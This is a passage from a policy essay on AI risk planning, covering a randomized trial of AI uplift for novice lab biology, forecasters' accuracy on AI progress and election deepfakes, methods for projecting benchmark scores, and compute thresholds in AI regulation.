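The second study measured *uplift*, how much better people do a task with AI than with the other tools available to them. Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of summer 2025. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work with harmless materials on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus. They got goals, a stocked laboratory and an inventory that included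 things they didn't need, but no instruction in how to do the tasks.

Shen Zhou Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported that 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict this result. Some of the 77 were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts.

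| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But they expected AI to multiply the success rate by only about 1.3, while superforecasters expected it to double. The trial's best statistical estimate of the effect on the core tasks, which pools information from all the tasks, was also about 1.3. The match may be luck, since the survey included only 17 virologists.

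### What the trial can and cannot show

Active Site assigned people at random, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI, so the comparison is much better evidence than a benchmark score. It gives planners a figure for how often beginners succeed at all, which experts had disagreed about. It also makes very large effects unlikely. The pooled estimate is that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the classifiers don't explain the result.

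The trial is much weaker evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people finished that one or two more successes would have reversed the order of the groups. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculated that, with the rates they got, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The trial was likely to find no significant difference even if AI helped a lot, so a planner can't conclude from that result that AI gave no uplift.

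Smaller results suggest that AI helped somewhat. People with AI succeeded more often at growing human cells (69% compared with 55%), and did so about six days sooner. More of them got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, and those with AI found it less helpful in the eighth week than in the second.

The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials, which Active Site supplied, and then combine all the steps into one project. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks and study at night, which the rules forbade. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image of their work for a model to examine. Trials of beginners also provide little information about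 trained biologists.

The trial's most obvious limit is the age of the models it tested. At the start, participants had systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only in August. When Active Site published the results in February 2026, those first models were at least eight months old. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), counted four new leading models during the trial. The author proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether benchmark scores still mean what people think they mean. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the author's estimate of the cost of one well-known biology benchmark, but it took four people more than a year, so skilled staff are a bigger obstacle to repeating it than money.

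### Bad hands or bad advice?

People disagreed about why so few participants succeeded. One explanation was that they lacked *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. If that is the obstacle, better models may not help much. The other explanation was that mid-2025 models gave poor advice, in which case the result could go out of date quickly.

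Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at a task that required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, choose a method for joining them, and then join them by hand. The first two steps need only a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct pieces but only 12 had finished the task, which suggested that about four in five of them had failed at the lab work.

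But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, some of them wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. If only those 29 could have succeeded, the success rate at the bench was 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

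If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to choose correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished this task, roughly twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the hands-on work. Those 25 would also still have had to complete the other core tasks. Even so, the possible gain is large enough to make the 5.2% a poor guide to what beginners could do with the models of late 2026.

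Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further, arguing that lab inexperience gives weak protection because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. They work at SecureBio, which aims to reduce biological risks, so they have reason to stress the danger. One result from the trial supports their argument, as more than half of the people without AI learned to grow human cells, a task experts had expected to be difficult without a teacher.

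The forecasters, by contrast, lowered their estimates. Before the trial, they had expected 27% of people using 2025 models to succeed. After seeing the results, they told Parry and colleagues that if the trial were repeated with newer models, they would expect 7% of people with AI to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They were right to take the result seriously, but their new forecasts are so close to the trial's 5.2% that they may have replaced one anchor with another. Their median estimate of epidemic risk fell less, from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

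### Newer evidence

No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models. The other studies' results differ widely, largely because their participants did different tasks.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners worked on biology problems at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, much the same ones that Active Site used in its laboratory trial, so better models can't be the main reason the results differ.

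The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evidence that conflicts with Active Site's. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. The institute also found that beginners with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That finding comes from internal studies, which outsiders can't examine as closely as a published trial, so it is a reason to doubt the Active Site result but not to discard it.

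Company trials suggest that uplift has grown, at least for work on paper. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists such studies since 2023. In 2024 Anthropic found no significant uplift from Claude 3 in a trial with 30 experts. In 2025 it reported that people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. The trial designs differed, so the results don't show exactly how much the models had improved.

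Some companies have also changed what they compare a new model with. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which beginners had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous flu virus. The control group used another AI model, Kimi K3, instead of the internet. This is a reasonable way to find out how much risk releasing one more model would add. But if every developer compares its model only with the previous one, a large total increase can go unnoticed. If each new model made beginners 10% more likely to succeed than the last, no single release would look alarming, yet the success rate would almost double after seven releases. Trials should therefore keep one fixed comparison, such as the internet without AI. Reflection's trial involved no laboratory work, and the company says its laboratory trials for more capable models are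 at an early stage.

The scenario of a beginner asking a chatbot for instructions may be going out of date. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that do some biological design work themselves and let experts test far more designs. In a laboratory test included in *ABC-Bench*, an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a robot, which then successfully assembled DNA. If a machine does the physical work, a lack of practical skill is a much weaker safeguard. Repeating trials of beginners doing lab work by hand would not reveal that change.

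Outside biology, the UK institute commissioned a trial of AI-assisted hacking by people below expert level. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Anyone using its results for a plan in 2027 will have the same problem of relying on older results.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

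Planners also overestimated the effect of a capability that already worked. In 2024, more than 60 countries held national elections, and many officials feared that deepfakes would deceive voters on a large scale. That January, a World Economic Forum survey of experts ranked false information as the most serious global risk of the next two years, with AI as one of the main reasons. The fear had some basis. Shortly before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire got a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary.

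Later evidence was much less dramatic. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 cases of AI use in the 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the false information its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 27 viral examples of AI content across the British, French and European Parliament elections, and no sign that they had changed a result.

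None of these sources is ideal. Meta has an interest in playing down the problem, Kapoor and Narayanan are well-known critics of exaggerated claims about AI, and nobody can count the fakes that went unnoticed or spread in private messages. But they agree with one another, and large-scale deception by AI would have been hard to miss.

The planners had judged the technology correctly, since anyone could copy a voice cheaply in 2024. But they wrongly assumed that people who spread false information lacked convincing material. A misleading caption on a real photograph was already convincing enough, and reaching people who would believe it was harder.

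Whether the response was over-preparation depends on the specific policy. After the New Hampshire calls, American regulators ruled that existing law on automated calls covered AI voices. The ruling took little effort and would have been worthwhile even if no one had copied Biden's voice again. A broad ban on edited political video would have been harder to defend, because it would also have banned satire and ordinary campaign advertising. The results from 2024 are a weak guide to later elections, because AI video has become far more convincing since then.

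Meanwhile, the same tools were causing other harms. Bommasani and colleagues listed scams and sexual images made without consent among the risks that already had clear evidence of harm. A planner who looked only at elections would have missed these harms while preparing for a less certain one.

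## Projecting capabilities forward

A plan has to work for months or years after its capability baseline is measured, so planners can't avoid making a projection. If they leave out future capabilities, they are in effect projecting that capabilities won't change.

### Three ways to extend a measurement

Suppose a planner knows the best scores on a test a year ago and today, and wants to estimate the best score nine months from now. The simplest forecast is *no change*, which repeats the latest value. It works well for many quantities, and forecasters use it as a baseline that more complex methods should beat.

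A *straight line* adds the same amount in every period. If the score rose by 12 points over the past year, it will rise by another 9 over the next nine months.

Straight lines suit test scores badly, because no score can exceed 100% and a rising line sooner or later does. Forecasters can avoid this by drawing the line through the *log-odds* of the score. If a model solves a share *p* of the problems, its log-odds are

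*L* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A score of 50% has log-odds (*L*) of 0, a score of 88% about 2, and a score of 12% about −2. The planner works out how much *L* rose last year, assumes that it will keep rising at the same rate, and converts the projected *L* back into a score with *p* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*L*</sup>). The resulting curve is S-shaped, rising slowly near 0%, fastest at 50%, and slowly again near 100%.

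Some other quantities have no upper limit and tend to grow by multiplying. An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. If the time horizon doubles at a steady pace, then

*H*(*t*) = *H*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>

where *H*<sub>0</sub> is the horizon today, *t* is the time from now and *d* is the doubling time. With a horizon of 3 hours and a doubling time of six months, the horizon a year from now is 3 × 2<sup>2</sup>, or 12 hours. The formula works equally well for a young company's revenue.

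### A worked example: FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Expert mathematicians wrote them for Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI, and a typical problem takes a researcher several hours. In late 2024 the best model solved 2% of them. By the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's review of forecasts for that year.

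The score had risen by 38.7 points in about a year. A planner who extended that rise in a straight line for nine months would have added 29 points and expected about 70% in September 2026. In log-odds, the score had risen by 3.52, from −3.89 to −0.38. Adding three quarters of that gain, for the nine months, brings it to 2.26, or about 91%. The reported score was 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

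The advantage of log-odds here depends on the starting score. In December 2024, within weeks of the 2% result, OpenAI reported about 24% for its new model o3. If the planner starts from 24%, the straight line gives 53% and log-odds gives 55%, so the choice of curve hardly matters. Neither starting score is obviously right. A newer model had already beaten the 2%, but the 24% was OpenAI's own measurement, and Epoch AI's best result for o3 was closer to 18.7%.

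The scores also come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors, according to its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The corrected version came out on 12 June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 problems corrected and 5 removed from the main set of 300. The 2%, 24% and 40.7% scores are from the old version, and the 94% is almost certainly from the new one. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores across the board, so part of the rise to 94% came from the corrections rather than from better models.

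A rough way to make the scores comparable is to assume that models failed every faulty problem. About 57% of the old problems were sound, so the planner divides each old score by 0.57. The 40.7% becomes 71%. This corrects too much if models got some of the faulty problems right, but it shows how sensitive the projections are:

| Projection for September 2026 | Old scores, from 2% | Old scores, from 24% | Rescaled, from 2% | Rescaled, from 24% |
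|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 41% | 41% | 71% | 71% |
| Straight line | 70% | 53% | 122% | 93% |
| Log-odds | 91% | 55% | 98% | 86% |

The no-change forecast is too low in every column. The straight line comes closest to 94% in the last column, but the main reason to prefer log-odds for scores is that it never gives an impossible answer. Early in 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the old version, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Starting from 2%, the log-odds curve reaches 50% in February and the straight line in March, so this result doesn't show which method is better either.

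The faulty problems may also have led one forecaster to draw the wrong lesson. The forecaster, who wrote Epoch AI's review, had expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of 2025, and thought even 75% would have been a reasonable forecast because about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. When the score was only 40.7%, the forecaster blamed an overreaction to o3. On the rescaled figures the models scored about 71%, so a forecast of 75% might have been nearly right about their capabilities and missed the reported score largely because of the faulty problems.

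Other tests have the same weakness. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) reports that physicists checked six physics benchmarks and found that most of the supposed model errors they examined were faults in the questions, reference answers or grading. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one benchmark rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. That is a rise of 1.4 in log-odds, as much as FrontierMath scores gained in about five months of 2025 if the planner takes 2% as the starting score. A planner who put both physics scores on one chart would see what looked like rapid progress, even though the model hadn't changed.

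### Time horizons and the doubling time

For time horizons, most of the uncertainty is in the doubling time, *d*, and a difference of a few months in *d* greatly changes the capabilities planners should expect. Suppose the horizon is 3 hours now and a plan has to last two years. By the end of the plan, the horizon would be 12 hours if *d* is 12 months, about 32 hours if *d* is 7 months, and 192 hours, or nearly five weeks of full-time work, if *d* is 4 months.

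Many experts don't seem to think in doublings when they forecast AI progress. For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly asks AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts about AI. When the eighth survey opened in April 2026, the record time horizon on METR's software tasks was 1.5 hours at an 80% success rate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and 8 hours by 2030.

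These two answers imply very different growth rates. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, while going from 3.4 to 8 hours by the end of 2030 means doubling about every 39 months. If the seven-month pace continued, the record would pass 8 hours around September 2027. People who picture the horizon as growing by about an hour a year would give similar answers, though some experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, and medians of separate questions don't have to agree. Superforecasters expected 8 hours sooner, by 2028, while the median member of the public expected it in 2037.

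On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, nearly the experts' forecast for the end of December. The 50% horizon also moved faster than expected. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a forecast from mid-January that looked clearly too low by early March.

Fitting a doubling time to the jump from April to May would be just as wrong. The record doubled in 18 days because one strong model entered the data. At that pace, it would exceed 20 years of full-time work by the end of December. A planner needs results from several models over a year or more, and should check how much *d* changes when the newest model is left out.

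### Where forecasters expected too little

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is one of the best tests of AI forecasts because its participants made their predictions long before the outcomes were known. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 superforecasters and specialists took part from June to October 2022 and were rewarded for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

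The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress on four questions. One was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. The other three questions were about how well language models would do on benchmarks. Across all four, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

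Events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, so a single miss could be bad luck. The four questions also aren't independent tests, since the same unexpected burst of progress would make the forecasts on all of them wrong. Still, the results favour the AI specialists, who before the olympiad had given the outcome nearly four times the probability that superforecasters did.

Forecasts about research mathematics missed by decades. Todd describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. There are seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize, and people had solved only one.

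It took less than two years. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list several of the results from 2026:

- In May an OpenAI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane.
- In July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5.
- In August OpenAI published AI results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

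In September an OpenAI model produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved it, but that formal validation could take several years. In October OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented a broad range of further results from the same model. Todd counts hundreds of important open problems solved by then.

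Other groups had expected a Millennium solution sooner than the researchers did, but not this soon. On the Metaculus question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035, even though the question required the AI to work alone and a journal to publish the proof. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters an easier version, which also counted solutions found with substantial help from AI (LEAP, 2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. A solution in 2026 wouldn't refute that forecast. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, an estimate he calls "woefully off".

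One reason for these misses is that nobody had a score to extrapolate. An open problem is either solved or not, so until the first success there are only failures to record. Todd had also suspected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as FrontierMath requires, and having new ideas. A planner could have taken rising scores on known problems as a reason to predict an earlier date, but could not have calculated the year from them.

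Todd's review covers about 18 months of forecasts by several groups. In March 2025 he argued that AI might match people in every area by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks he was too cautious. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances the leaders predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

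He gives two reasons for his errors. First, progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Under the log-odds formula, doublings of low scores are also nearly equal steps (0.71 and 0.81 for these two).

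Todd's review is useful but not neutral. He chose which forecasts to discuss, scored himself and looked at a period of unusually fast progress. He also compares a FrontierMath score of 40% at the end of 2025 with 94% in September 2026 without adjusting for corrections to the benchmark's problems. This makes his forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 look further off than it was.

### Where forecasters were close, or expected too much

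The tournament in which superforecasters did badly on AI is also good evidence for keeping forecasts near present values. Over all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. This shows that clever, motivated people often move away from the present value when they would have done better to keep it. The institute attributes the result partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so it doesn't show that assuming no change is a good rule for AI benchmarks.

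Superforecasters and specialists both overestimated progress in clean energy. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes a year, and specialists expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million, so the forecasts were too high by factors of 32 and 60.

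Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and clean energy, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. The two groups were about equally accurate over the tournament as a whole, so a planner can't choose between them by credentials alone. Taking the median forecast helped more, since it was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but no such evidence that it beat extending existing trends.

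Forecasters also did well on AI benchmarks when they had recent scores and only a year to predict. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to predict its end. Epoch AI's review compares their median answers with the results:

| Measure | Value given or known at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
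| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

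These people were far from anchored on current scores. They expected a twentyfold rise on FrontierMath, and scores rose by that much. The median forecast was nearly perfect, but it combined two errors that cancelled out. People who answered before o3 came out were about 30% too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high.

The respondents weren't typical planners. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and X, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But the other half, who expected this later, forecast the benchmark results about as accurately. Accuracy apparently depended less on expecting fast progress than on having good recent data and forecasting over a short period.

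The ranges people gave were reasonable too. They could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, whereas the studies Tversky and Kahneman reviewed had found much worse overconfidence. For revenue, though, only 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

The survey's revenue forecasts were too low partly because they started from an outdated baseline. Respondents saw a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of it dated from August 2024, and the correct total for December was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the figure they saw. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $21.8 billion, so the old baseline explains roughly 40% of the miss. The rest came from underestimated growth, since revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year and many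 respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

Projecting 2026 revenue from the previous year's growth rate would again have given too low a figure. If the three companies' revenue had kept growing 4.8-fold a year, it would have reached about $70 billion by July. By then OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year, according to figures Todd cites. Superforecasters had expected those two to reach $90 billion by December. Even in the AI 2027 scenario, which describes very rapid progress, the leading company's revenue was well below what Anthropic was earning in September.

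### How a trend can bend or break

A trend's rate can change. Scores level off as they approach the highest achievable score, which FrontierMath shows can be well below 100% if many problems are faulty. Growth that depends on ever larger spending slows when money, chips or electricity run short. But a trend can also speed up, as it did in 2024. Todd's habit of splitting the difference between the old and new rates was a reasonable response to that uncertainty, though it proved too cautious. A planner in the same position could calculate both projections and plan for the range between them, since a single average doesn't show how far apart they are.

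A trend breaks when the next value doesn't follow from the earlier ones, which can happen when a new method appears. o3, a *reasoning model* that works through a problem at length before answering, raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24% in a month. Planners couldn't have predicted the date of that jump from the earlier scores. They then had to decide whether to expect another jump soon, a return to the old pace, or something in between. Those who answered the AI Digest survey after o3 leaned slightly too far towards expecting more jumps.

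The measure used to track a trend can also change. OSWorld's maintainers update it continuously, changed most of its tasks in July 2025 and take a tenth of them from live websites, so scores from different months aren't strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records corrected problems and software upgrades even before the 2026 audit. An AI Digest question about whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high became unanswerable when OpenAI removed the category in April 2025.

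A planner can guard against this by recording the test version, the settings and the organisation that ran the test beside every score. If the test has changed, it is best to run the older models on the new version, as Epoch AI did for some notable models after its correction. Otherwise, the planner should start a new series and state that there is no trend yet.

Benchmark scores can stay on trend but stop predicting how well models do real work. RE-Bench tasks come with clear feedback and rarely have to run alongside other work, unlike research inside an AI company. Models passed the human expert level on RE-Bench in 2025, but that alone doesn't show that they could run a research project. The forecasters in the AI Digest survey predicted such scores better than they predicted revenue or public concern, for which they had less data.

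### When to stay near the present value

Predicting that a quantity will stay near its present value is a good forecast when it has changed little over past periods of the same length and nobody can point to a force that would speed it up. This is true of total energy demand, which the IEA projected well, and of quantities that depend on building factories or changing laws. A superforecaster interviewed in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* compared driverless cars to a battery that charges quickly as capabilities improve but discharges slowly because regulation happens city by city. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

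Forecasting no change is also sensible for an unlikely event over a short period. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a Metaculus question by the users clearthis and Caracoa, 73 forecasters put the chance of a solution before July 2025 at 1%, and no solution came. But someone who had renewed that forecast every few months would have been badly surprised in September 2026. Each new forecast should account for what has changed, and by the middle of 2026 AI was solving open problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

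A planner is anchoring if they know that a quantity has been changing quickly, have no particular reason to expect it to stop, and still forecast a value close to today's. They can check their forecasting method by testing it over a past period as long as the plan. For a two-year plan, they can use the data available two years ago to forecast today's value, assuming in turn no change, a straight line and a suitable curve, and see which forecast comes closest. If assuming no change is much less accurate, the planner needs a specific argument for assuming it now, such as a shortage of chips or a test on which scores are already near the maximum. If the curve is less accurate, as it probably would have been for carbon capture, enthusiasm about the technology isn't a good enough reason to use it.

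Recent changes in a forecast deserve the same check. In its eighth survey, LEAP repeated a question from nine months earlier about how much AI will affect society by 2040, on a ten-level scale. The expected level rose by only 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters, although benchmark progress had beaten many of the panel's forecasts since then. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert had expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so the score is shaky. The small revision might reflect anchoring on earlier answers, but it might also be justified, because benchmark scores are weak evidence about society in 2040.

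Progress is hardest to project on a new test with a single low score. *FrontierMath Erdős* consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved by August 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems $300 worth of computing per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, which is two problems, and the others scored nothing. Because the list and budget were fixed, these scores include failures, which companies rarely announce. A planner who assumes no change will expect 3% a year later. If scores rose as fast in log-odds as FrontierMath scores did from 2% in 2025, the score a year later would be about 50%. But that rate comes from problems with known answers, and some of the 68 may be far harder than the rest. With only one measurement, a reasonable projection is a wide range that includes both figures, which the planner can narrow once newer models have been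 tested.

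## Setting thresholds and commitments that can outlast today's systems

Unlike a forecast, which can be a wide range, a rule needs a point at which a duty begins. People who write AI laws and company policies can tie that point to an input such as computing power, a capability that testers measure, or harm that has already happened.

Thresholds based on inputs such as computing power are the easiest to check. A developer knows roughly how much computing power a model will need before training begins, and an auditor can compare that figure with records of chips and electricity. But computing power isn't dangerous in itself, so these thresholds work only while it is a good guide to what models can do. Capability thresholds measure the danger more directly, but they depend on tests, which stop being useful when every new model passes them or when the danger comes from an ability that nobody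 tests.

Duties that depend on harm, such as reporting accidents or paying damages, need almost no forecasting. They also go out of date slowly, although a legal definition that counts only deaths and property damage might miss a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Their main weakness is that they take effect only after harm occurs. *Lead time* is the time from the first sign of a risk to a working safeguard, including detection, decision and implementation. Suppose AI-assisted fraud costs a country €1 million a month and doubles every three months. If the lead time is nine months, fraud will cost €8 million a month by the time the safeguard works. A country could bear that loss, but few people would accept the same delay for an engineered epidemic.

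### Computing power

The EU, the US government and California have all used the number of arithmetic operations in training to pick out models that need attention:

| Rule | Line | Main duties above the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Test the model adversarially, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025 |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10<sup>26</sup> (10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Tell the government about training plans and safety tests | President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
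| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Publish safety information and report critical incidents, with further duties for companies earning over $500 million a year | In force since January 2026 |

The first two thresholds reflect the models of 2023. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model that year, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The EU's threshold was just below that figure, and the American one was about five times that figure. California kept the American threshold two years later.

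A fixed line drifts as developers learn to train more efficiently. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a developer can match a model that takes *C*<sub>0</sub> operations today with only

*C*(*t*) = *C*<sub>0</sub> / *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

operations after *t* years. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses a threefold yearly gain in efficiency and a threefold yearly rise in computing power as an example. These are illustrative figures, but they show how a line of 10<sup>25</sup> would age:

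| Years after the law | Operations needed to match a model that was at the line when the law began | Largest training run, if it started at the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If training efficiency triples each year, developers could reproduce that ability in a model below the EU's compute threshold after about 2.1 years. If efficiency only doubles each year, it would take about 3.3 years. The rule would not cover the new model, even though it would be no safer than the original.

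The same line can also become too strict. After three years it would cover models trained with a twenty-seventh of the computing power of the largest, including many that no longer worry anyone. Lawmakers who want to cover only the most advanced models should raise the line each year, while those who want to cover a particular dangerous ability should lower it. In this example, the two lines would differ by a factor of 729 after three years, so a law should state which purpose its line serves.

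A count of training operations also leaves out what happens after training. A reasoning model can do better on a hard problem if its user pays for more computing time, even though its training total stays the same. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that AI laws largely assumed developers would get more capable models by scaling up *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. By then, companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use.

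Progress sped up around that change. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Reasoning models appeared at roughly the time of the speedup. However, developers also used more *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The EU and California count the computing operations used in that stage towards their thresholds. Only the computing power used when people run the model is left out entirely.

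Defenders of these thresholds accept most of this. AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use computing power as a first filter to choose which models to examine, then base safeguards on the results. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has acted in line with this view. In 2024 he vetoed a bill that would have put heavy duties on models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, partly because smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold but mainly requires transparency.

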